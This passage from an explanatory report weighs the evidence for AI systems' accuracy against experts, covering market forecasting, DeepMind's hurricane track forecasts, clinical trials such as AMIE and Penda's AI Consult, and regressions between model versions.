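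The 95% interval for its weight ran from 0.12 to 0.47, so the benefit is unlikely to be luck if that interval is right. But the interval may be too narrow, because the five forecasts about each market share an outcome and so aren't independent tests. This was also a backtest, where outcomes can leak into the forecasts. Leaks are especially damaging when testing whether a forecaster adds information to the market price, because a leaked outcome is information the price lacks. In the same team's live test, which had no leaks, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but with only 64 resolved markets, that difference could easily be luck.

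Vaticinus Research reached a much less favorable conclusion about ForecastBench's standard models, using 370,972 forecasts from 25 rounds. It compared the logarithmic scores of two statistical models, one that predicts outcomes from the market price alone and one that also uses the AI's forecast. Adding the AI's forecast improved the score by about 0.001, which means giving the actual outcome about 0.1% more probability in relative terms. For superforecasters, the improvement was about 0.09, or roughly 9% more probability. Newer AI models did no better than older ones.

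The superforecasters' figure comes from one round. When Vaticinus Research scored the superforecasters and the models on the same 56 questions, the superforecasters' advantage was 0.087, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177. This is decent evidence that the superforecasters did better, but the size of their advantage is very uncertain.

The models' near-zero result is better established, but it applies mostly to models that lacked the tools of tournament entrants. A model that can't search for news is unlikely to have information that traders lack. In one of Alur and colleagues' backtests, letting the model search for news improved its Brier score from 0.116 to 0.085, even though it wasn't given the market price, which scored 0.096. Vaticinus Research found a somewhat larger contribution, about 0.004, from outside teams' systems with research tools, but it almost disappeared when their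 best round was excluded. So the two studies can both be right. Incremental skill probably comes from finding and interpreting information, and a model given only a question and a price has little of that skill.

### Forecasting the Federal Reserve

The *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI did about as well as the market, and the newspaper concluded that the AI couldn't yet identify where the market was wrong. That may be because the AI based its forecasts partly on the market's. Before the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers."

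Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when its superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance. The market was in the low 90s, and the AI dropped below 90% before rising again. The Fed did cut rates, but an event with a 92% chance usually happens, so one success is weak evidence that the extra confidence was justified. The extra confidence also improved the score very little, because a 92% forecast has a Brier penalty of only 0.0064 when the event happens. If the Fed had held rates steady, a 100% forecast would have received the worst possible Brier penalty and an infinite logarithmic one.

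The Fed normally makes eight rate decisions a year, so the test can have covered little more than a dozen, too few to rule out a modest advantage for the AI. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, a system that derives its forecasts from the market will rarely provide a basis for departing from it, even if its average score is good.

### When a forecaster leaves the consensus

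Good Judgment's record on the 2026 Senate elections shows that a good score can include few real departures from consensus. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on 16 races, assuming that the Democrat won in Alaska, where the count wasn't finished. The two favored different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. He won, and that race accounts for about 40% of the superforecasters' lead. The superforecasters were also more confident than Polymarket about the Democrats who won in Ohio and Michigan. If one national swing toward the Democrats explains all three results, they are evidence of only one correct judgment.

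Average scores can hide this problem in AI systems too. A system that matches the market by copying it has no record of departures. If a system instead matches the market with independent forecasts, the formula gives it a weight of one half, and the best response to a disagreement is to take the midpoint. The AIA Forecaster's weight is one third, so a market price of 40% and a forecast of 70% combine to make 50%. Its record supports moving partway toward its forecast, but someone who switched to 70% would on average do worse than someone who stayed with the market.

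Cassi's record is harder to apply because its system checks its forecasts against the consensus. In the version that Bastani and colleagues describe, a language model reviews, and may change, any forecast that differs a lot from the market price. This step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01. Cassi's record is therefore evidence for trusting departures from consensus made after such a review. The same models without that step could be much less reliable when they contradict the market.

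Agreement between AI and human forecasters isn't always reassuring either, because comparing them can't reveal an error they share. According to Alexander, the best of both have underestimated AI progress every year. In one of Alexander's examples, they gave only a 5% chance in summer 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year.

The most direct evidence would come from questions where a system's forecast was far from the market price. ForecastBench publishes the forecasts, prices and outcomes, so researchers can compare the system's score with the market's on those questions alone, but they would need many of them. In the earlier example of a model that forecast 90% where experts forecast 70%, 100 questions were too few to tell which was better and 400 were enough. If a system departed that far from the price on a tenth of the 250 market questions in each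 round, it would take 16 rounds to collect 400 such questions.

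## How did AI models earn a place in hurricane forecasting?

Hurricane forecasters learn whether they were right sooner than most people who forecast politics or the economy. The US National Hurricane Center predicts a storm's path and strength no more than five days ahead, and satellites and aircraft then observe what the storm does. After each season the center scores its own forecasts and those of the models its staff consult, and publishes the results. This record helped a Google DeepMind model become one of the center's best-regarded aids little more than a year after its first public release.

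### How the center makes and checks a forecast

While a storm is active, the center issues an official forecast every six hours. It gives the storm's position and strongest sustained wind at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the models that forecasters work from. Dynamical models simulate the physics of the atmosphere, statistical models extrapolate from earlier storms, and consensus models combine the results of other models. One consensus model, HCCA, weights its components by their past performance and adjusts for their biases. A hurricane specialist reviews all of these and decides on the official forecast.

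After the season, the center's staff work out each storm's "best track," a smoothed history of its position and strength. A forecast's track error is the distance between the predicted position and the best-track position at that time. Its intensity error is the difference between the predicted and best-track wind speeds. The center averages these errors separately for each lead time (how far ahead the forecast was made). If forecasters issue a special update between regular forecasts, the original still counts, so they can't improve their scores by replacing a bad forecast.

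Some storms are easier to predict than others, so the center also runs a simple formula that uses only the storm's recent behavior and the habits of past storms. If the formula's average error is *e*ᵦ and the forecast's is *e*, the forecast's skill is

100 × (*e*ᵦ − *e*)/*e*ᵦ.

In the Atlantic in 2025, the formula missed by an average of 190.6 nautical miles at two days and the official forecast by 53.4, giving the official forecast a skill of 72%. (A nautical mile is about 1.15 miles.) The center also uses past errors to draw the cone on its public maps, from circles just large enough to contain two-thirds of its errors over the previous five years. The cone's width therefore doesn't depend on how confident forecasters are about a particular storm.

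### DeepMind's first season

Before forecasters relied on AI, *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (DeMaria, 2024) applied the center's scoring procedure to AI weather models' forecasts of storms from 2023. The models predicted tracks about as well as the best existing models, but they predicted intensity worse than a simple formula did. Although none of the AI models was clearly the best, adding them to the center's consensus reduced its track errors by up to 11%, more than the official five-day forecasts typically improve in five years.

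In June, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced an experimental model that generated 50 possible scenarios for each storm, up to 15 days ahead. The National Hurricane Center and its partners tested the new AI models before using them for operational decisions, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Forecasters then began consulting the models during the 2025 season.

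The center compared the average of DeepMind's scenarios with the official forecast, using only occasions when both were available. These are the average track errors in nautical miles, from Cangialosi and colleagues:

| Lead time | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
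| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

At three days, the model was 18% more accurate than the official forecasts in the Atlantic, though Cangialosi and colleagues describe its lead there at up to three days as slight. By comparison, the official three-day forecasts were only 5% better than their average for the previous five years. In the eastern Pacific, the model and the official forecasts were equally accurate at one day, but the model was 27% more accurate at four. At three days, the model also beat HCCA and the other consensus models in both oceans, which is impressive because combined forecasts usually beat single ones.

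The model had no such advantage on intensity. In the Atlantic, the model and the official forecast were both off by an average of 14.6 knots (about 17 miles per hour) at three days. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was more accurate at every lead time, with an error of 10.5 knots at three days compared with the model's 12.9.

Hogsett says the official forecast surpasses any individual model. This fits the center's averages for 2023–25, which leave out the DeepMind model, but not the center's track figures for 2025. Forecasters could generally see the DeepMind model's track before issuing their own, since the comparison covers only guidance available in time for the official forecast. Copying the model's track would have made their Atlantic track forecasts more accurate, on average, through day four. Their caution was still reasonable, because the model had almost no record of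 live forecasts at the start of the season.

### The *Nature* paper and the 2026 season

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext*, published in *Nature* in August 2026, reports that on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Its lead over the official forecasters is smaller, roughly 9 to 15 hours. Based on interpolation between the center's 2025 figures, the model's track error at 72 hours matches the official error at about 63 hours in the Atlantic and 57 in the eastern Pacific. The live season is stronger evidence than a test on past storms, because nobody knew the outcomes when the model made its forecasts.

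Through September 6, 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts beat the National Hurricane Center's official ones by as much as 30% at five days. On intensity, the model did about as well as the official forecast, and the HCCA consensus model did best. These figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, and Michael Lowry reported them in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The center normally publishes its own full verification in the spring.

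The 30% figure combines the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific, and the mix of storms was unusual. By the end of the season, the Atlantic had produced 10 named storms and the eastern Pacific 20 (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*). The only Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, formed in October, so the September figures include no Atlantic hurricanes. In 2025 the model's five-day lead came entirely from the Pacific, and pooling that year's Atlantic and eastern Pacific forecasts gives a lead of about 6%. Some of the rise to 30% may therefore reflect where the storms were rather than an improvement in the model.

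DeepMind's model later did well in the Atlantic, on the track of Isaias. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the model correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models at first sent the storm toward southeastern Louisiana. But the model predicted the storm's strength less well than the center's blended forecast did.

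### Why this record is persuasive

Both sides forecast the same storms in advance, and no panel has to decide afterwards which answer sounds better. The best track involves some judgment, because the center's own staff smooth it, which can move a storm's recorded position by five or ten miles. Two of the four people who wrote the 2025 verification, John Cangialosi of the center and Jonathan Martinez of a research institute at Colorado State University, also co-wrote DeepMind's *Nature* paper. But any error in the best track affects both sides' scores, so it is unlikely to explain a lead that averages 15 nautical miles over a season.

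The human baseline is much stronger than in most of the medical comparisons. Unlike the generalists in Microsoft's study, the forecasters were specialists doing their normal job with their normal tools. Their official Atlantic track forecasts also set accuracy records at every lead time in 2024, according to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025).

Hurricane forecasters also get feedback quickly. They learn how a five-day forecast turned out after five days, and by then may have issued about 20 more for the same storm. A physician who rejects a diagnosis of arteritis may not find out for months whether she was right, as happened with the missed lung cancers in the English X-ray study, and may never find out if the patient goes elsewhere.

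### Many forecasts, few storms

The record looks larger than it is because forecasts are checked so often. The 2025 track comparison contains almost 1,900 pairs of forecasts across all lead times, but they come from only about 24 storms. If a model gets the winds steering a storm wrong, it may repeat nearly the same error every six hours for days.

Suppose each storm supplies *m* forecasts, and the gaps between the two sides' errors have a correlation of *ρ* within a storm. Then *n* forecasts provide about as much information as

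*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. The Atlantic comparison at five days has 59 forecasts. If they came equally from eight storms and *ρ* were 0.5, they would be worth about 14 independent forecasts. The official forecast's lead of 4.6 nautical miles at that range is therefore very weak evidence that it was really better.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) avoids this problem by counting each storm once. It tested FGN, a related DeepMind model, on storms from 2025. For about 90% of 41 storms, FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual path than the European forecasting center's physics-based ensemble did. This is strong evidence that FGN predicts storm paths better than a leading conventional system, but not that it does so better than human forecasters. FGN tended to predict winds that were too weak.

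Such a bias is most dangerous in the storms for which forecasts are hardest to test. Rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day, happened 23 times in the Atlantic in 2025. Only one storm, Melissa, made landfall at Category 5, the highest rating. A season's average mostly measures performance on weaker storms, and it could take many years to learn which side better predicts storms like Melissa.

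A model's good record on forecasting a storm's track also doesn't show that it can forecast intensity. The European center's AI model beat the official track forecasts in 2025 but showed essentially no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). In August 2026 the center's researchers introduced a correction for this weakness. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues attribute the weakness to a persistent tendency to underestimate storms in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (2026).

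### The two records are no longer independent

Forecasters have been reading AI models' output since late June 2025, and in 2026 the center added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). When the official forecast now does as well as the model, that may be partly because forecasters used the model. Cases where the model does better are harder to dismiss, because forecasters could have matched its accuracy by copying its forecast.

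The model also depends on experts. DeepMind trained it partly on expert-curated observations of nearly 5,000 storms, and physics-based models helped create the baseline from which AI models learn. The model's record was built while that work continued, so it doesn't show how the model would perform if the work stopped.

### What forecasters say they still add

Forecasters don't fully understand why the model succeeds. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that this makes them "a little uncomfortable." DeepMind also considers it an open question how the model predicts intensity so well from such coarse data. The center still adopted the model, which suggests that a good enough record can partly make up for not knowing why a model works.

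Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, told AFP that the specialist is now "more important than ever" because an algorithm doesn't examine live aircraft and satellite data to determine a storm's current structure. These observations could reveal a broken leg of the kind Meehl described, a decisive fact that the model lacks. But in 2025, whatever forecasters learned from them wasn't enough, on average, to beat the model's track forecasts at most lead times.

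Forecasters have a better case on consistency. Individual models can swing from one run to the next, while forecasters prefer gradual changes because officials use the forecast to decide whom to evacuate. According to Lowry, the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its forecasts jumped erratically. Franklin thought the official forecast settled on the right track faster. Average track error doesn't measure consistency, so part of the forecasters' deficit in accuracy may be a deliberate choice, though nobody has published how large a part.

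The best evidence that forecasters add accuracy comes from their intensity forecasts. Five days before Melissa struck Jamaica, when it was still a tropical storm with 40-knot winds, they predicted it would arrive as a Category 4 hurricane. Their intensity forecasts for that storm beat every model's up to four days ahead, according to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, while DeepMind's track forecasts were as good as the official ones or slightly better. DeepMind says its model helped the center predict the storm's rapid strengthening. If so, the forecasters used the model's information and still improved on its intensity forecasts.

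## What do tests on future cases and live patients show?

A diagnosis can change the course of an illness because it determines the treatment, whereas a forecast doesn't change a hurricane's path. Tests on live patients can therefore show whether people do better when their clinicians have a model to consult, as well as how often the model is right. A model can be right very often and still make little difference to anyone's health.

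### Four designs, from weakest to strongest

The weakest design withholds recent cases from the developers and tests the finished system on them, as Nori and colleagues did with their 56 newest cases. This prevents developers from tuning the system to the test, and if the cases are newer than the training cutoff, the system is less likely to be recalling answers from its training data. But the researchers still pick the cases afterwards, and each case is a tidy, completed record.

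In silent running, the model reads current patients' charts and records an answer that nobody treating them sees. The hospital in the fever example could do this every evening for each new patient. This would be a prospective test, meaning that the design is fixed and the answers are recorded before anyone knows the outcomes. The model has to use that evening's chart, with half the test results missing. Because the model and the clinicians answer without seeing each other's answers, silent running also gives the cleanest disagreement set. The German mammography study by Lehnen and colleagues was close to silent running, except that the AI's flags could lead to a biopsy.

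Silent running can't test a model's treatment plans, because patients get only the treatment their physicians chose. A biopsy could show that the model was right about arteritis, but not how its treatment plan would have worked out. Silent running also becomes hard to defend if the model's unread output is a warning that a patient may be about to go blind.

A single-arm study lets every participant use the system, usually with a clinician watching. It shows whether patients will use the system, what breaks in practice and whether there is obvious harm. It has no comparison group, so it can't show that patients did better than they would have without the system.

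A randomized trial randomly assigns patients or clinicians to groups with or without the system. If patients' health differs between the groups by too much to be luck, the system is the likely cause. This is the strongest design for showing that a system helps patients, although silent running is better for counting who was right in each disagreement.

Prospective studies are more convincing when researchers preregister them, which means publicly recording the main outcome, sample size and analysis before enrolling anyone. If a useless tool is tested on 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and a team that chose its main outcome afterwards could report that one. Preregistration also makes it easier to notice when a team stops early because the numbers look good, or never publishes, but it doesn't fix a study that measures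 the wrong thing.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), posted in March, tested Google's AMIE with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. AMIE had previously worked only with actors and written cases. (Peter Brodeur also led the *Science* comparison.) The preregistered single-arm study included 100 adults with urgent care appointments. Up to five days before the visit, each patient typed answers to AMIE's questions and received a list of possible diagnoses. A physician watched every chat live, with instructions to stop it if there was a risk of harm, the AI distressed the patient or the patient asked. The patient's own doctor received the transcript before the appointment.

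The supervisors never had to stop a chat. That is reassuring about common dangers but is little evidence about rare ones, because a system that needed stopping in 3% of chats would still complete 100 chats without a stop about one time in 20. Supervisors did sometimes interject, for example to correct AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming. The study appeared in *The Lancet* in October (Schaekermann 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, the published version reports one hallucination and five chats in which somebody added clinical information. A doctor also rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE made the patient anxious by mentioning a possible cancer.

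Two of the 100 patients never had their appointment. For the other 98, three internists who hadn't seen AMIE's output determined the final diagnosis from the chart eight weeks later. AMIE listed up to seven diseases for each patient, and its list included the final diagnosis for 88 patients (90%). That diagnosis was in the top three for 73 patients and first for 55 (56%).

The final diagnoses used to score AMIE for these figures weren't fully independent of it. For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so the chart reviewers relied largely on the conclusion of the treating clinician, who had been sent AMIE's list. AMIE did somewhat better on these patients, which could be because its list influenced the clinicians or because these patients had simpler illnesses. In a survey, clinicians said the transcript helped them prepare for 33 of the 44 visits for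 which they had read it, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient. The team didn't show it to the patient or the doctor, so this part of the study was closer to silent running. Physicians who didn't know the source of each plan rated AMIE's and the primary care clinicians' plans about equally appropriate and safe, but rated the clinicians' plans more practical (*p* = 0.003) and more cost-effective (*p* = 0.004). The clinicians had the advantage of meeting the patient, and probably also knew what the clinic could easily arrange. Nobody carried out AMIE's plans, so their effects on patients are unknown.

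The patients were also easier than a clinic's usual mix. They had a single complaint, spoke English and owned a computer, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. They also tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients. Halfway through, the team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow, so the record covers only about 50 chats with each. The researchers seem right that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management."

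The next step is to add a comparison group. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (February 2026), Schaekermann and Chen announced a trial with the American healthcare provider Included Health. It would recruit patients nationwide and compare Google's conversational AI with standard practice, pending ethics approval. No results had appeared by early December.

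### Fewer errors in Nairobi

The longest series of tests on live patients comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check what clinicians type into the patient's record, then shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, and a clinician can ignore yellow. Red opens a warning that the clinician must read and acknowledge before going on, but doesn't have to obey.

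Penda adopted this design after an earlier version that gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. Clinicians used that version in about 60% of visits and often disregarded correct advice.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits after Penda gave the new version to about half of its clinicians. Independent physicians rated the records of a sample of visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues also report one diagnostic error avoided for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. These figures imply that without the tool, the raters found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half, which left a lot of room for improvement.

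In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. This difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap may be partly because the raters judged written records. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write down more, and the largest improvement was a 32% reduction in history-taking errors. The tool could make clinicians look more thorough just by getting them to record answers to questions they would have asked anyway. When GPT-4.1 rather than physicians rated the visits, the measured improvements were larger, at 19% for diagnosis and 22% for treatment, perhaps because the tool and the rater were both OpenAI models with similar criteria for a good note. The authors worked for Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result.

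### A randomized trial with patient outcomes

Penda then hosted a randomized trial of nearly the same tool, run by outside researchers. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomized 103 clinical officers, 52 of them to use AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unexpected emergency care, or suffering from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Neither the callers who collected the outcomes nor the family physicians who decided which ones counted knew which group a patient was in.

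Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other. But the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, which distorts this raw comparison if treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others. At one clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another the split was 90 to 585. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The difference was not significant, though the best estimate is a modest benefit.

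The experts again preferred the AI group's records. In 2,000 visits they reviewed, clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and likewise for an appropriate treatment plan. This suggests better decisions, but the software also let clinicians copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may come from text the model wrote. On more specific checks, clinicians with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever or at diagnosing hypertension and malnutrition.

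### Why modest benefits need enormous trials

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. That was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. Suppose treatment fails for 20 of every 1,000 patients, and better decisions could have prevented eight of those failures. The other 12 happen because, say, the patient can't afford the medicine or the best treatment doesn't work. If the model catches six of the eight mistakes and clinicians follow its advice in half of those cases, three failures are prevented and the failure rate falls only from 2% to 1.7%.

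To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the 5% level, each group needs about

1.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients. The 1.5 is the trial's own allowance for the fact that one clinician's patients tend to have similar results. The squared difference at the bottom is what makes small benefits so expensive to find.

| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Patients needed in total |
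|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.0% | 6,900 |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.7% | 95,000 |
| Death or hospitalization | 0.37% | 0.27% | 150,000 |

The last row uses the rate in the trial's control group as its baseline. In that group, 17 patients died or went to the hospital, compared with 14 in the AI group. The trial's sponsor hired two academics to study a possible extension, and their simulations also showed that detecting modest differences in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients. The sponsor and its partners decided not to extend the trial.

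The result therefore makes a large short-term benefit unlikely at these clinics, but doesn't rule out a modest one. It is even weaker evidence of how accurate GPT-4o was. An accurate model will show no benefit if clinicians ignore it, or if patients would recover whatever anyone prescribed, as with a cold. Penda already had regular audits and feedback, so its clinicians may have made fewer mistakes for the model to catch than clinicians elsewhere would. And 14 days is too short to see most of the benefit of catching a condition like high blood pressure.

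The trial's review of 1,000 red alerts gives more direct evidence about the model. The experts rated 92% of the model's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts judged the clinician's choice unjustified in 72% of cases, so they must also have objected to many of the cases where clinicians followed the advice only partly.

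These alerts are the closest the trial comes to a set of disagreements, and the model did well on them. But no later outcome showed who was right, and the experts judging the advice could recognize it as the model's. The model's instructions also tied it to Kenya's national guidelines, and in the 2025 version a missing temperature or blood pressure reading was enough to trigger a red alert. So when AI Consult contradicted a clinician, it was often restating the expert consensus, as AMIE did in the test with actors.

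### Faster but no more accurate

In September 2026, news outlets reported that Prof. Valmed, diagnostic software certified in Europe, had saved doctors time without making them more accurate. The software is a language model with access to medical sources. The reports were based on the ALLIANCE trial, which Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues had posted as a preprint in August, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026). A registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, listed the trial before it had enrolled anyone.

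The ALLIANCE study randomized doctors and used written cases instead of live patients. According to RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three rare-disease cases taken from published reports, first unaided and then with either Prof. Valmed or their usual resources.

| | Prof. Valmed | Usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before getting help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
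| Correct after getting help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Prof. Valmed by itself was also right 33.3% of the time, which helps explain the result. In the earlier trial with 50 physicians, GPT-4 did better than the doctors, but they failed to benefit from using it. In ALLIANCE, the tool did no better than doctors could by looking things up themselves for three and a half minutes. With only three cases, though, one different disease could have changed the scores a lot.

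Halving the time has some value for a busy doctor. Worryingly, though, the doctors' average confidence with Prof. Valmed was 57%, far above their 33% accuracy, and Kremer and colleagues found signs that they relied on the tool too much. AI assistance also doesn't always save time. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with medical students, reported in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*. Students with a language model were more accurate than those with conventional resources, but took an average of 505 seconds per case instead of 287.

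### Advising and overruling

AMIE, AI Consult and Prof. Valmed all left the decision to a clinician, as the tools in most trials do. Clinicians discard some good advice and some bad, so these trials can miss the benefit of good advice that goes unused, and can make a model look safer than it would be on its own. In Nairobi, clinicians were free to ignore the 42 red alerts out of 1,000 that the experts considered unsafe or inappropriate, whereas a system with the power to overrule clinicians would have acted on all 42.

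Testing a model that overrules clinicians would take a different trial. The clinician and the model would each commit to a plan, and whenever the plans differed in a way that mattered, the patient would be randomly assigned to one of them. Patients for whom the plans agreed wouldn't need to take part, since they would get the same treatment either way.

Such a trial could be much smaller. Suppose the two sides disagree about 100 of every 1,000 patients, and treatment fails for 6% of those patients on the clinician's plan and 3% on the model's. Across all 1,000, that is three fewer failures, the same benefit that would take 95,000 patients to detect in a trial like Penda's. A trial of the disagreements alone would need about 1,500 disputed patients, who would turn up in about 15,000 visits. (Part of the saving comes from randomizing patients one by one instead of by clinician.)

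Doctors can ethically randomize a patient only when they consider both plans reasonable, so the trial would leave out the disagreements in which they are surest that the model is wrong. The woman with the fever could enter if her doctors merely thought infection more likely than arteritis, but not if they were convinced that steroids would kill her.

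## Does a record carry over to a new model version, place or kind of case?

A trial that needs 1,500 disputed patients could take a year or more, and by the end the developer may have replaced the model, leaving the hospital with good evidence about a system it no longer uses. Even if the model stayed the same, the evidence would come from particular clinics and the patients who happened to visit them. Applying a track record to a different system, set of instructions, set of tools or population is an inference that needs separate support.

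### A newer version

Brodeur and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, but they expect newer ones to do at least as well, and average scores support this. *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions*, a meta-analysis of biomedical tests, found that accuracy rose from 59% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to 82% for GPT-4 and 90% for the models from GPT-4o to o1. *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks requiring multi-step reasoning* (Rajesh, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 104 problems in analyzing genetic data. GPT-5.2 solved 36 that GPT-4o had failed, and failed only five that GPT-4o had solved.

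But a new version that is more accurate overall can still be less reliable when it disagrees with experts. In the earlier example, the hospital's model diagnosed 296 of 400 fever patients correctly and was right in 56 (70%) of the 80 disagreements where only one side was correct. Suppose its successor diagnoses 304 correctly, but disagrees with the physicians more often and is right in 90 (64%) of 140 such disagreements. If the hospital required a model to be right in at least two-thirds of them, the successor would fail even though the old model passed.

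Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, looked for new errors by asking GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 public test questions 50 times each. They counted a new version as reliably worse on a question if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test ruled out luck. On 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, the average success rate rose from 63.4% to 65.7% and then 67.1%, but the first upgrade was reliably worse on 5.0% of the questions and the second on 4.4%. Xu and Wu chose tests that were neither very easy nor impossible for the models, so these shares would probably be lower in routine work.

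The 500 questions included 57 on medicine, where accuracy went from 71.3% to 68.1% and then 74.4%. With so few questions, the dip is weak evidence about medicine in general. Still, a hospital that switched to GPT-5.5 for its higher average would have gotten a model that did worse on the test's medical questions.

Chatbots' clinical advice can also change over time. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* gave chatbots the same 12 scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some of the new answers were closer to the guidelines and others were further from them.

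Some studies can't find new errors because of how they are designed. *A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations* tested OpenAI's later models only on the questions that both GPT-4 and GPT-4o had failed, so it couldn't show whether the later models would miss questions that either earlier model had answered correctly.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether warning signs, such as the new model's low confidence, could predict which answers an update would turn from right to wrong in small open models. No sign worked best across all tasks and updates. Sending the riskiest-looking 10% of questions back to the old model fixed some new errors but lost some new correct answers, and it clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three cases they highlight.

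A model's name may not identify its version. In August 2026 OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT while its Codex and ChatGPT Work products kept the July version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, criticizes medical reviews for pooling results for "GPT-4" although the name covered several versions that behaved differently.

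The same model can also behave differently in a new setup. *MedSkill-E²* (2026) tested revised "skills" for AI agents that do medical tasks. With the revised skills, one model got 39 tasks right that it used to get wrong, and four wrong that it used to get right, for a net gain of 35. But on tasks that involved screening clinical evidence, it gained one and lost three.

### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known case in medicine of a track record failing to carry over involves sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model's AUC at three sites was 0.76 to 0.83 (0.5 is no better than chance).

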